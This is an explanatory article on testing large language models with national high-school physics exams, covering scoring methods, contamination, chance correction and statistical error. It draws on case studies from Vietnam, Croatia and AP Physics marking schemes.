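# National High-School Physics Exams as a Test of Large Language Models

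## How a language model is made to sit a national physics exam

A national physics exam is a standardised paper that school-leavers sit across a whole country or province. The result counts towards a school certificate, a university place, or both. England has its A-levels, Slovenia its general matura, and Croatia its state matura, which is one of the criteria for university admission (Lišnić and Gaurina, 2025, *Large language models in physics*). The US Advanced Placement (AP) exams serve a similar purpose, although a private body, the College Board, runs them. In most countries, a state examination centre or a licensed exam board commissions a new paper each year from teachers and university physicists, who write it to a published syllabus.

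The candidates have followed that syllabus, often for two years or more. The exam is meant both to certify that they learned it and to rank them. Ranking them requires some questions that most candidates get wrong, but for the certificate to be fair, the questions must stay within the course, so a well-prepared candidate seldom meets a wholly new kind of situation.

A large language model is a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to answer questions. Although these models have never taken a physics course, researchers, newspapers and companies have given them physics exams since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the scores have risen quickly. *GPTEval* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of early tests, describes how Gerd Kortemeyer gave ChatGPT the homework, programming exercises and exams from a first-year university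 physics course. It scored about 53%, just enough to earn credit. As of late 2026, the leading models score close to full marks on many school exams. Teachers know roughly what else in physics a student who scores 95% can probably do, but it is much less clear what else a model with the same score can do.

Exam papers are convenient for evaluators because the exam board has already written and published the questions. The papers come with an answer key (the official list of correct options or final results) and often with a mark scheme (the official rules for awarding points to the steps of a written answer). Thousands of teenagers have also sat them. *Splošna matura iz fizike 2025* (2026) gives statistics on the candidates and questions in Slovenia's exam, along with the typical mistakes. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) built from Polish national exams,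 compared the models' yearly averages on the middle-school papers with the pupils' averages. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 38.2% used human exams or other existing material.

### From the printed paper to a percentage

The evaluator starts by downloading the exam and its answer key and choosing which years and questions to use. This choice affects the score. Questions that require drawing a graph are awkward to give to a chatbot, but leaving them out removes points the model might have lost, while the students' average still includes those questions.

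Old papers also carry a risk of contamination, the presence of exam questions or their solutions in a model's training data. Boards post past papers online, tutors post worked solutions, and companies train models on text from the web, so a model may have been trained on the same questions it is tested on. If so, part of its score is recall, and the score alone doesn't show how much. Bean and colleagues expect some contamination even where developers act in good faith, and they warn that partly memorized answers and closely related material can spoil a result, just as exact copies can.

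Next, the evaluator must convert the typeset paper into input the model can process. Automatic text extraction can turn 10⁻³ into 10–3, and a model that reads this as a subtraction and uses 7 loses the point even if the rest of its calculation is correct. Figures are harder to convert. If the model is multimodal, meaning it accepts images as well as text, the evaluator can supply the figure unchanged. The evaluator can also describe the figure in words, or leave it out and hope the text is enough.

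In two studies, models scored lower on physics questions with figures than on text-only ones. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 96% of text-only problems from a standard university textbook and 79% of those with images. In *HiPhO* (2025), which used olympiad papers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86% on text-only questions and 67% on those with data figures. Both studies compare different sets of questions, so the ones with figures may be harder for other reasons.

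*SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 physics problems, which annotators prepared in four forms with the same physics and the same answer. The first form is all text. In the second, a diagram shows the structure of the system, such as the wiring of a circuit. The third also puts the labels and values into the diagram, and the fourth is a single image of the whole problem, with the text in handwriting. Average accuracy across 15 models fell from 49.2% on the first form to 46.1%, 38.7% and 35.8% on the others. The largest loss came when the models had to read quantities off the diagram and match them to the right objects. A hundred Chinese high-school students, tested on a subset of the problems, scored 54% on the all-text form and 56% on the all-image form. The problems range up to doctoral qualifying exams, so the models' scores are a poor guide to how they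 would do on a school exam. But the drop in accuracy means that an evaluator who types the values from a circuit diagram into the question is doing part of the model's work.

Describing a figure in words can also make a model do worse. *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (2026), a report on the winning entry in a contest built on that benchmark, points out that prose captions lose layout and connections, which the analysis often depends on. The contestants had the figure redrawn as structured vector graphics to keep them.

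The next step is to write the prompt, the instruction that goes in with the questions. Lišnić and Gaurina attached a whole exam booklet and asked for a table with the option letter in the first column and the explanation in the second. A language model writes from left to right, so with this format it has to give the letter before any working, unless it works on the problem beforehand. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, largely avoid this problem. The prompt's wording also matters, or did for the models of 2023. Mao and colleagues describe how researchers who looked for better prompts reached very different conclusions about ChatGPT's skill at translation from those who had tested it earlier. A strict output format also gives the model another way to make mistakes, and if a script reads the answers, a correct result in the wrong column may count as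 an error.

An exam result can depend on more than which model was used. Evaluators choose, or unknowingly accept defaults for, the maximum answer length, the amount of reasoning, and the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. They also decide whether the model may use tools. A calculator removes arithmetic slips, and web search on a past paper can turn up the official answers. The service through which a model runs may matter too. o4-mini got 84% of the Croatian multiple-choice questions right inside ChatGPT and 93% through Perplexity, an AI search service. It is hard to tell from the two marks whether file handling, search or luck made the difference. Companies also update their products without changing the name, so tests run in March and June may involve different models.

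An evaluator can score a model on its first answer, average its scores over several runs, take a majority vote across runs, or count a question as solved if any run solved it. Suppose a model gets a question right in 60% of its attempts. Its expected score on that question is 0.6, whether from one run or an average of many. With five runs, the right answer gets a majority about 68% of the time, and at least one run is right 99% of the time. A student gets one attempt, so only the score from a single run, or an average of such scores, is comparable to a student's mark.

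Multiple-choice answers are quick to mark. For written work, the evaluator has to choose between checking the final result and judging the steps, which can lead to different scores. *PhysElite* (2026), a test of olympiad-level problems, therefore reports both an answer score and a process score, which gives each step of the model's own derivation full, half or no credit. Other language models do this grading, which is now common because physicists' time is expensive.

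Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested such automatic markers on 1,151 answers to questions from English school exams (GCSEs, taken at 16, and A-levels) and university textbooks. GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote the answers. Three human markers, given the question and a reference answer, agreed unanimously on only 76.7% of them, even though most questions carried one or two marks. Without a solution, a panel of five models differed from the human consensus by an average of 12.7% of the available marks. The difference fell to 8.3% when the models were given the correct solution and rose to 31.6% when they were given a deliberately false one. The automatic markers were at least partly following the reference instead of checking the physics, so an error in the answer key carries over into the scores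 and affects correct answers most.

The result is usually a raw score, the share of available points the model earned, before any adjustment for difficulty. This score depends on how the questions are weighted. Suppose an exam has 24 one-point multiple-choice questions and 12 three-point written questions, and a model earns 90% of the multiple-choice points and 60% of the written points. Weighting by points, as an exam board would, gives 72%, while averaging over questions gives 80%. Boards then convert points into grades, using boundaries that may shift from year to year. Some exam bodies also use item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate the chance of a right answer to the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty.

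### One problem in two formats

Nearly every national physics exam mixes two kinds of question. In a multiple-choice question the candidate picks one of a few printed options. In a free-response question the candidate supplies the working, words, graphs or diagrams. Here is a problem that could appear as either:

*A horizontal force of 20 N pulls a 4.0 kg crate from rest along a level floor. Friction is 8.0 N. How fast is the crate moving after 6.0 m?*

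The resultant force is 20 − 8 = 12 N, so the acceleration is 12/4.0 = 3.0 m/s². From v² = 2as, v² = 2 × 3.0 × 6.0 = 36, and the speed is 6.0 m/s.

As a multiple-choice question, it might offer A 4.2, B 6.0, C 7.7 and D 9.2 m/s. Each wrong option comes from a particular mistake: A from dropping the factor of 2, C from ignoring friction, and D from adding friction to the pull. As a written problem, it might carry four points, one each for the resultant force, the acceleration, a valid relation between speed and distance, and the final speed. The marking scheme might let errors carry forward, so that a candidate who makes an early error but continues correctly loses only the point for that error. It might still give no point for a final speed based on invalid physics.

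One candidate forgets friction and gets an acceleration of 5.0 m/s² and a speed of 7.7 m/s, but the rest of the working is correct. Another finds the right acceleration but calculates the time as distance divided by acceleration, 6.0/3.0 = 2.0 s, and then the speed as 3.0 × 2.0 = 6.0 m/s. The formula for time is wrong (its units are seconds squared), but it happens to give the right value with these numbers.

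| Faulty solution | Multiple choice | Written, by mark scheme | Written, final result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets friction, gets 7.7 m/s | 0 of 1 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Uses an invalid formula, gets 6.0 m/s | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The mark scheme puts the first candidate ahead, while the other two methods put the second ahead by the widest possible margin. An evaluator who gives a model written problems but compares only the final numbers is effectively using short-answer questions, which leave less room for lucky guesses but still ignore the working. Bean and colleagues write that, in general, multiple choice is easy to score but can be gamed, while free text is more realistic but costs more to evaluate.

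### Two corrections to a percentage

Blind guessing earns 25% on four-option questions. Chance correction takes out the marks expected from it. Suppose a candidate knows the answer to a share *c* of the questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. The expected score is then p = c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for *c* gives

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

With four options, correcting for guessing lowers 84% to 78.7%, 40% to 20%, and 25% to zero. The correction changes low scores most, so it matters more for the models of 2023 than for those of 2026. It also makes the crude assumption that a candidate who doesn't know the answer picks at random from all four options. A candidate who can rule out two options has an even chance of guessing correctly, and one who always falls for an attractive wrong option gets a negative score.

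The other formula concerns luck in the choice of questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 84% on 122 questions, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16/122), or about 3.3 percentage points. The model's rate on a much larger set of similar questions could therefore be roughly between 77% and 91%. On a single paper with 24 multiple-choice questions, the standard error for the same score is 7.5 points, which is larger than many of the differences between models. The formula treats questions as independent draws, so it understates the error when several questions depend on the same figure. It also breaks down at the top of the scale. A score of 24 out of 24 gives an error of zero, though a model with a true rate of 90% would get that score about one time in twelve. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues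 reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

The same model can get different marks on repeated runs of the same paper, because chance affects the wording of each answer. Averaging ten runs reduces this variation, but not the separate error that comes from the paper's particular selection of 24 questions. A single run cannot distinguish these two sources of error, so an evaluator has to repeat the exam to learn how stable a mark is.

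### From a mark to a claim about understanding

Suppose a model gets 90% on last year's paper. People draw conclusions of very different reach from such a number, and these form a chain:

1. The model got 90% on this paper.
2. It would get about 90% on other papers of the same exam.
3. It can solve school physics problems in general, whoever wrote them and however the page presents them.
4. It understands the physics.

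Only the top line of the list reports a measurement. How many of the lines below it are justified depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score supports what people claim about the ability behind it. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed it for traits, such as personality, that they could not measure directly. Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that "validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of what people take the score to mean. So a conclusion that is sound when an eighteen-year-old takes a physics exam may be unsound when a language model takes the same exam.

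The measurement theorist Michael Kane built a procedure around this view, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts it to machine learning. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw and list the conditions under which it would follow from the score. They then collect evidence for and against each condition and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The paper also splits the usual conclusions into steps that closely match the chain, each with its own conditions.

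A result on one exam paper generalises to other papers of the same exam if the questions are independent of the model, if they are a random sample from one stable source, and if there are enough of them. Contamination breaks the first condition. The second holds only loosely, because exam boards pick questions to cover the syllabus and may change style from year to year. The standard error gives a measure of the third.

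Judging a model's grasp of school physics in general from its exam score is extrapolation, and it requires that the model perform similarly across related problems and formats. Exam questions are an unrepresentative sample of physics problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition without calculators, whose writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success there would not predict success with larger numbers. They add that human exams rarely repeat a question in different wordings, since a student who can answer one version can usually answer the others. Models have often been less consistent. Among problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved as text, Xiang and colleagues found that it also solved 64.8% when they were presented as images.

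The claim that a model understands physics goes furthest beyond its exam score, and more questions of the same kind cannot establish it. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from score to understanding conceptualisation, and it requires an argument that the problems capture what is essential to the ability. With students, examiners can rely on the unspoken argument that nobody can memorise tens of thousands of solved problems, so a teenager who does well on new questions has most likely grasped some principles. A language model can store far more, so that argument does not fully carry over.

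Messick describes several ways a test score can mislead. The test may be too narrow to support the claim, as a written exam is if "physics" includes handling apparatus. It may be easy for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Messick's 1995 example is a sight-reading test that uses a piece some of the musicians already know by heart, which is essentially the same problem as contamination. Or the test may be hard for an irrelevant reason, like a science test written in difficult prose and given to poor readers. Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is open to dispute, and figures in physics exams are a good example. Misreading a smudged scan is not a failure at physics, but failing to tell which resistor the label "6 Ω" belongs to is, because physics teachers teach that skill.

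More modest claims need less support, and a ranking of models may hold up even when their exact scores do not. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the example of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. When other researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, models scored 11 to 14% lower but stayed in the same order. In physics, even the order can depend on the form of the question. Xiang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 200 problems. When the problems were presented as text, Claude led by 74% to 71%, a gap no larger than the standard error of either score. When each problem was presented as a single image, Gemini led by 66.5% to 46.5%.

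## Past papers checked against the official answers

The easiest way to test a model on a national exam is to give it an old paper and compare its answers with the answer key. Nobody has to read the working, so one or two people can test many models on many papers. A Vietnamese team did this in 2023 with two chatbots, and two Croatian researchers did it in 2025 with fifteen combinations of model and service.

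### Vietnam: two chatbots of 2023

Vietnam's high-school graduation exam used to give physics candidates 50 minutes to answer 40 four-option questions, each worth 0.25 points out of 10. *Evaluation of ChatGPT and Microsoft Bing AI Chat Performances on Physics Exams* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat on five such exam papers, 200 questions in all. At the time, ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Bing Chat ran on the newer GPT-4 and could search the web.

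| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.0 | 6.25 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.75 | 6.1 |
| Bing Chat | 5.5 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 7.25 | 6.6 |
| Students' mean | 5.57 | 6.72 | 6.56 | 6.72 | – | 6.39 |

The student means in the last row come from the official exams, while the chatbots answered the "illustrative" papers that the education ministry publishes each year to show schools what the exam will look like. Bing Chat scored slightly above the student mean in three of the four years with student data, so the means don't support Dao and colleagues' conclusion that both chatbots did worse than Vietnamese students. Both chatbots did score below the most common student mark every year (7.25 in 2022, for example). But an illustrative paper may be a little easier or harder than the official one, which could easily account for a difference of a few tenths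 of a point.

The yearly scores are also noisy. On 40 questions, a score near 61% has a standard error of about 7.7 percentage points, or 0.8 on the ten-point scale. Neither chatbot's scores show a trend beyond this noise, and five such scores are weak evidence for the paper's claim that ChatGPT was the steadier of the two.

Even Bing Chat's lead is doubtful. Both chatbots got the same 97 of the 200 questions right, and both missed another 43. ChatGPT alone was right on 25 and Bing Chat alone on 35, and only these 60 questions help show which was better. If the two were equally good, the difference between these counts would have a standard error of √60, or about 7.7 questions, so chance could explain the actual difference of 10.

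Vietnam's examiners sort questions into four levels: knowledge, comprehension, application and high application. The physics results are broken down by question number rather than by level, but the papers run from easy to hard. Roughly the first 20 questions test knowledge, the next ten comprehension, and the last ten the two application levels. Across five papers, ChatGPT got more than half right at every position up to question 32 and less than half from question 33 on. Bing Chat's results fell at about the same place. With only five questions at each position, the exact point of the drop is uncertain. But from question 32 onwards, the two chatbots were almost never both right. If both guessed at random, they would both be right one time in sixteen, so their successes on the hardest questions look a lot like luck.

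For mathematics, *Investigating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT in Mathematical Reasoning and Problem Solving* (Dao and Le, 2023) gives percentages for 250 questions from the same exam, sorted by level. ChatGPT got 83% right at the knowledge level, 62% at comprehension, 27% at application and 10% at high application. At the highest level it answered 3 of 29 questions correctly, where blind guessing would average 7. Attractive wrong options may have misled the model, as they mislead students. These figures can't replace the missing physics ones, but they show the same kind of decline.

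Two of the physics answers that Dao and colleagues print show how ChatGPT reasoned. In one question, light passes through two slits onto a screen that slowly moves away, and the task is to find how many times a bright fringe appears at a given point. The correct answer is 7. ChatGPT calculated a wavelength of 4 × 10⁻¹² m, which is outside the range of 380 to 640 nm given in the question. It then arrived at 749 fringes but chose option A, which is 4.

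The other question, from the highest level, asks for the voltage across the coil in an alternating-current circuit with a variable capacitor. ChatGPT left the frequency out of the reactances, which measure how strongly the coil and the capacitor oppose the current. It set the capacitor's reactance equal to the resistance without giving a reason. Then it subtracted one voltage from another as if they were ordinary numbers, although the two peak at different times. It still reached the correct answer, option D, which is 40 cos(100πt + π/2) volts. The paper counts this as a rare success at the highest level. Bing Chat asked for the coil's inductance and resistance, which aren't needed to solve the problem, and gave no answer.

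Memorised answers probably explain little of ChatGPT's score. OpenAI said the training data ended in September 2021, and ChatGPT averaged 61% on both the 2022 and 2023 papers and the three earlier ones, though with so few questions this is only a rough check. *VNHSGE* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2023), which describes the larger dataset the papers came from, notes that Bing Chat could search the web. Bing Chat beat ChatGPT by 32 percentage points in history but by only 5 in physics. Some combination of web search and a stronger model evidently helped more with recalling facts than with calculation.

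These results are now out of date. Vietnam has since changed the exam's format, and *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the official 2025 and 2026 exam papers. Across 18 complete papers in physics and other subjects, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.67 out of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 9.64.

### Croatia: fifteen combinations in 2025

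The Croatian state matura has one booklet of four-option questions worth one point each and another of extended questions worth two to four points. Between April and June 2025, Lišnić and Gaurina tested six models inside ChatGPT, seven through Perplexity, and one each through Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek. They chose these services because, by their own observation, Croatian schools use them most. The exam papers date from 2019 to 2024 and contain 122 multiple-choice and 57 extended questions. That makes five exam papers, at about 24 multiple-choice and 11 extended questions each.

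The researchers uploaded each booklet as a single file and opened a new session for each year. They accepted only the first answer, with no retries or clarifications. For the extended questions, they compared only the final result with the official one, allowing some tolerance for rounding. They dropped one model because it stopped working during the tests and another, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro running through Perplexity, because it would not process some of the files. Partial misreadings of a booklet therefore lowered a model's score, but a complete failure to read one excluded the model from the results.

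In the table below, the "corrected" column applies the chance correction for four options. "Repeats" is the share of multiple-choice answers that stayed the same when the researchers asked the questions again.

| Model and service | Multiple choice, % | Corrected, % | Extended, % | Repeats, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ChatGPT | 93 | 91 | 89 | 99 |
| o4-mini, Perplexity | 93 | 91 | 77 | 94 |
| o4-mini, ChatGPT | 84 | 79 | 75 | 92 |
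| R1 1776, Perplexity | 82 | 76 | 70 | 70 |
| DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek | 77 | 69 | 54 | 88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, Perplexity | 76 | 68 | 68 | 85 |
| o4-mini-high, ChatGPT | 75 | 67 | 84 | 90 |
| GPT-4.5, ChatGPT | 75 | 67 | 63 | 97 |
| Sonar, Perplexity | 75 | 67 | 53 | 86 |
| Grok 3 Beta, Perplexity | 69 | 59 | 49 | 84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Perplexity | 68 | 57 | 63 | 64 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 66 | 55 | 39 | 86 |
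| GPT-4.1, Perplexity | 64 | 52 | 63 | 72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Copilot | 59 | 45 | 35 | 84 |
| GPT-4o mini, ChatGPT | 36 | 15 | 42 | 93 |
| Average | 73 | 64 | 62 | 86 |

The models did much worse on questions with figures. Of the 179 questions, 45 had a picture, graph or diagram, and the models averaged 51% on these. Combining this with the other averages gives about 75% for the 134 questions without figures. The questions with figures were a quarter of the total but accounted for about 40% of the errors on average. The best model, OpenAI's o3, missed 12 of the 45 figure questions and only two or three of the others. GPT-4o mini got 10 of the 45 right, while random guessing on the 36 that were multiple-choice would get 9 right on average.

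Questions with figures may also involve harder physics, and the Croatian data can't show whether the figures or the physics caused the lower scores. Xiang and colleagues found that models did worse when the same problems were put into different visual forms, so harder physics is unlikely to be the full explanation. Lišnić and Gaurina add that models often asked the user to describe a figure or read values off it. A student at home could reply, but under the first-answer rule these requests went unanswered.

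To test consistency, the researchers repeated the multiple-choice questions over several weeks. They left out questions with figures because a model that can't read a figure may give answers that vary at random. The average agreement of 86% therefore covers only the questions on which one would expect models to be most consistent, and agreement would probably be lower on the whole exam. High agreement also doesn't imply high accuracy. GPT-4o mini repeated 93% of its answers but got only 36% of the multiple-choice questions right in the main test. Low agreement does limit accuracy, because at most one of two different answers to a question can be correct. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer on 36% of the questions between two runs, its average accuracy over those runs can't have been above 82%.

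The models o3 and o4-mini chose the same option on 91.8% of the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers suggest that similar design or training data may be the reason. High accuracy also explains much of the agreement, because two models that each get 93% of the questions right must agree on at least 86% of them.

Slower models tended to do better. o3 averaged 327 seconds per multiple-choice booklet, or about 14 seconds a question, while Perplexity's Sonar took 20 seconds for the whole booklet. Across the 15 combinations, the correlation between time and accuracy was 0.58 for multiple choice and 0.73 for extended questions. Without o3, the multiple-choice correlation drops to 0.49, which is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Services also run at different speeds for causes unrelated to the models' reasoning.

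The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between o4-mini and o4-mini-high, which is the same model set to reason for longer. On the extended booklets, o4-mini-high took 165 seconds and got 48 of the 57 questions right, while o4-mini took 65 seconds and got 43 right. On multiple choice, o4-mini-high took slightly less time than o4-mini and got fewer right. The five extra correct answers on the extended booklets are consistent with longer reasoning helping, but a difference of that size could also be luck.

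### Do the options make the exam easier?

The raw averages suggest that models handle multiple choice better than extended questions, 73% against 62%. Lišnić and Gaurina themselves describe the models as significantly more accurate on multiple choice. Some of that advantage comes from lucky guesses. Applying the chance correction gives

(0.73 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.64,

so the gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to 2.

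Some exams build this correction into the official score. The Physics GRE, a five-option test for admission to graduate school, gave one point for each correct answer and took off a quarter of a point for each wrong one. With C correct and I incorrect answers, the score was C − I/4. A blind guesser would average 20 right and 80 wrong out of 100, for a score of zero. If a candidate answers every question and gets a share p right, the score per question is

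p − (1 − p)/4 = (p − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5),

which is the chance correction for five options. Gupta (2023), in *Testing an LLM's performance on the Physics GRE*, gave such a paper to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard got 26 questions right and 72 wrong, and the service refused the other two. Its official score was 8 out of 100, in the bottom 2% of test-takers. Gupta also found made-up explanations behind some of its correct choices.

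The 64% estimate assumes blind guessing, but a model may rule out an option because its units are wrong or its value is absurdly large. If a model could eliminate one option on every question it couldn't solve and then guessed among the other three, a raw score of 73% would mean that it had solved about 60%. If it could always eliminate two, the figure would be 46%, and the extended questions would appear to be the easier booklet. An attractive wrong option has the opposite effect, because if models choose it more often than they would by blind guessing, the correction subtracts too much. So 64% is a reasonable middle estimate, but the remaining two-point gap is not evidence that either booklet is easier.

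The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-4o's corrected multiple-choice score is 16 points above its extended score, while GPT-4o mini's is 27 points below. Without GPT-4o mini, the averages would be 67% and 63%.

GPT-4o mini's score of 36% on multiple choice is surprisingly low. It found 42% of the final results without any options, so if the two booklets were equally hard, it should have scored about 57% on multiple choice by solving 42% of the questions and guessing a quarter of the rest correctly. By the same reasoning, o4-mini-high should have scored 88%, but it got 75%. The multiple-choice booklets may have happened to contain topics that these models were bad at. The models may also have misread the options in the file or put letters in the wrong rows of the answer table, which would lose marks without any mistake in physics.

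A more basic limit of the comparison is that the two booklets contain different questions. To measure the effect of the format, an evaluator would have to give the same problems with and without answer options. Still, the correction shows that the raw gap of 11 points is poor evidence that written physics is harder for models.

### One model, three scores

The Croatian table includes three versions of o4-mini, tested on the same 122 multiple-choice questions. The model scored 93% through Perplexity, 84% in ChatGPT, and 75% in ChatGPT on the setting that reasons for longer. From the scores alone, a teacher could mistake these for three models of quite different ability.

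Could the gap between 84% and 93% be luck? Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error for the difference of

√(0.84 × 0.16/122 + 0.93 × 0.07/122) ≈ 0.040,

or 4 percentage points. The gap is 9 points, a little over two standard errors. Because both runs used the same questions, the better test is the one for ChatGPT and Bing Chat above, which counts only the questions that one run got right and the other got wrong. The published percentages don't give that count, but they do limit it. The two runs missed about 28 questions between them, so at most 28 can fall into this group. The net difference is about 11 questions, against a standard error of at most √28, or 5.3. That is again about two standard errors, and every question that both runs missed would strengthen the result. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though hardly an impossible one. The gap between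 75% and 93% is about four standard errors.

The difference in multiple-choice scores seems more likely to come from how the two services turn a booklet into input for the model than from Perplexity finding the official answers through web search. Of the 122 multiple-choice questions, 36 had figures, compared with only 9 of the 57 extended ones. Looking up answers should have helped with both booklets, since the official answers to both were online, but on the extended questions o4-mini got 77% through Perplexity and 75% inside ChatGPT, a difference of one question. Scores for each service on the figure questions alone, along with a few repeated runs, would help to settle the cause.

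The difference in scores between two ways of running o4-mini is as large as the difference between o4-mini and GPT-4.5 inside ChatGPT, which complicates comparisons between models. A score from this kind of test applies to a specific combination of model, service and setting, and may not carry over if any of them changes.

### What the final result leaves out

The Croatian study compared only final results on the extended questions, so invalid working could pass and mostly sound working could fail, as in the crate problem. The 62% average mixes both kinds of error, and we can't tell from it which is more common. To find out, someone has to read the working, as physicists did with models' answers to the US AP exams.

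Lišnić and Gaurina showed a sample of the models' answers to ten physics teachers, most of them with more than twenty years' experience. The teachers disagreed about the quality: one found many errors and called the solutions incomplete, while another reported that a model had solved 34 of 35 questions, the length of a whole paper, with accurate explanations. The same teacher pointed to an answer that had gone wrong because the model described an oscillation with a cosine where the exam booklet used a sine. Both functions can describe the same motion if the starting phase differs by 90 degrees, so if the question asked for that phase, the model could disagree with the key without any error in the physics. But the model failed to follow the booklet if the equation was given there with a sine. Such comments help identify problems, but ten teachers' comments on selected answers can't show how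 often the problems occur.

The scores aren't exam marks either. The study counts each question as right or wrong, while the real exam gives two to four points for an extended question and awards some of them for a partial solution. A typical paper has 11 extended questions, so the second booklet carries between 22 and 44 points, against about 24 for the first, which is between half and two-thirds of the total. A model that does much better on multiple choice than on extended questions, as Copilot did, would score lower under the official weighting than a simple average suggests, though partial credit may make up some of the difference. The published percentages aren't enough to work out what grade any model would have received.

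Uploading the whole booklet adds another difficulty. The service has to extract the text and match each figure and set of options to the right question, and the model then has to return some two dozen answers in the right order. If it skips one row, every later letter may end up beside the wrong question, and its score on the rest of the booklet falls to about the level of guessing. This is a realistic test of what happens when a student uploads a past paper, which was close to what the researchers wanted to know, but it is a less precise measure of ability in physics. Giving the models the same questions one at a time, as typed text with separate images, would have shown how many of the lost marks came from handling the document.

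Finally, the papers and their answer keys were public, so the models may have seen them in training. That would make the scores a less reliable guide to how a model will do on next year's paper, though it matters little to a student who only wants a correct solution to an old question. The published results pool all five papers, so readers can't see whether scores were lower on the most recent one. The 2024 paper may well have appeared after some of the models' training data ended, so a separate score for it would have been the most informative number in the study.

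## Written answers marked by physicists

In *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?*, Paul, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had three physicists mark chatbots' written answers to free-response questions from two algebra-based AP courses, using the College Board's mark schemes. AP Physics 1 is mainly mechanics, with waves and simple circuits in the earlier years, and AP Physics 2 covers thermodynamics, optics, electromagnetism and modern physics. The questions came from ten exams for each course, from 2015 to 2025 except 2020.

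The four models were GPT-4.1 mini in ChatGPT, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1. The researchers chose them because they were widely accessible, and gave them all the same exam-style prompt. They didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning or improved second attempts, to copy the way students normally use chatbots. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were stronger and already available in 2025, so the scores reflect the everyday chatbots of that year rather than the best ones.

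The comparison was uneven despite the single prompt, because only two of the four models reason before answering by default. R1 is a reasoning model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons unless the user turns this off. Claude Sonnet 4 does so only on request, and GPT-4.1 mini doesn't.

Automatic markers would have been a poor substitute for the physicists. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that some models gave high marks to solutions that a human would score near zero.

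### How a mark scheme awards partial credit

In question 4 of the College Board's *AP Physics 1* (2017), two teams of students build low-friction slides that launch blocks horizontally from lab tables. In part (a), both slides start at the same height above the tabletop, but team 2 has a lower table. Team 2 bends the end of its slide upwards so that both blocks leave at the same height above the floor. Block 2 therefore drops less than block 1 while on the slide and leaves it more slowly. Both blocks take the same time to fall to the floor, so block 2 lands closer to its table.

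In part (b), the tables and slides have equal heights and only the shapes of the slides differ. The blocks leave the slides at the same speed and land equally far away, but block 1 hits the floor first because its slide is steeper at the start, so it gains speed sooner. With g = 10 m/s², a block that has dropped 80 cm moves at √(2 × 10 × 0.80) = 4 m/s, while one that has dropped 5 cm moves at 1 m/s. A metre of nearly level track therefore takes a quarter of a second at the bottom of a slide and a second near the top.

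The question carries seven points. With the scheme, the College Board (2017) published three students' answers and explained their marks:

| What earns the point | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Tries to compare the blocks by conservation of energy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a) Launch speeds differ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (a) Both blocks take the same time to fall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (b)(i) Both lose the same potential energy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
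| (b)(i) Launch speeds are the same | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (b)(ii) Block 1 is faster on average, or reaches top speed sooner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (b)(ii) A valid reason for this | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Every point is for a step in the argument, not for ticking the right box, so a student who ticks the wrong box in part (a) can still earn points for the justification. But on one part of a 2021 question about turning forces, readers gave no points to any student who chose the wrong option, whatever the explanation.

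The scheme also lets errors carry forward, so a student who gets one part wrong can still earn marks for using that answer correctly in later parts. The main exception is a result that the student should have recognised as impossible, such as a speed greater than that of light. Some schemes include the carry-forward rule in the criteria for a particular point. In the College Board's *AP Physics 2* (2025) scheme, students earn a point for a statement about a gas's temperature that is either correct or consistent with their earlier mistakes.

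Student B discussed only the time in the air and got the last part wrong. Several of the models' answers contained the same mistake. According to Paul and colleagues, these answers had the two blocks reaching the floor together because both left the table at the same height. An otherwise correct answer with this mistake loses two of the question's seven points, or two of the 45 on the whole exam. A model can therefore get the most interesting idea in a question wrong and still score above 95%.

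### Good years, bad years and unstable rankings

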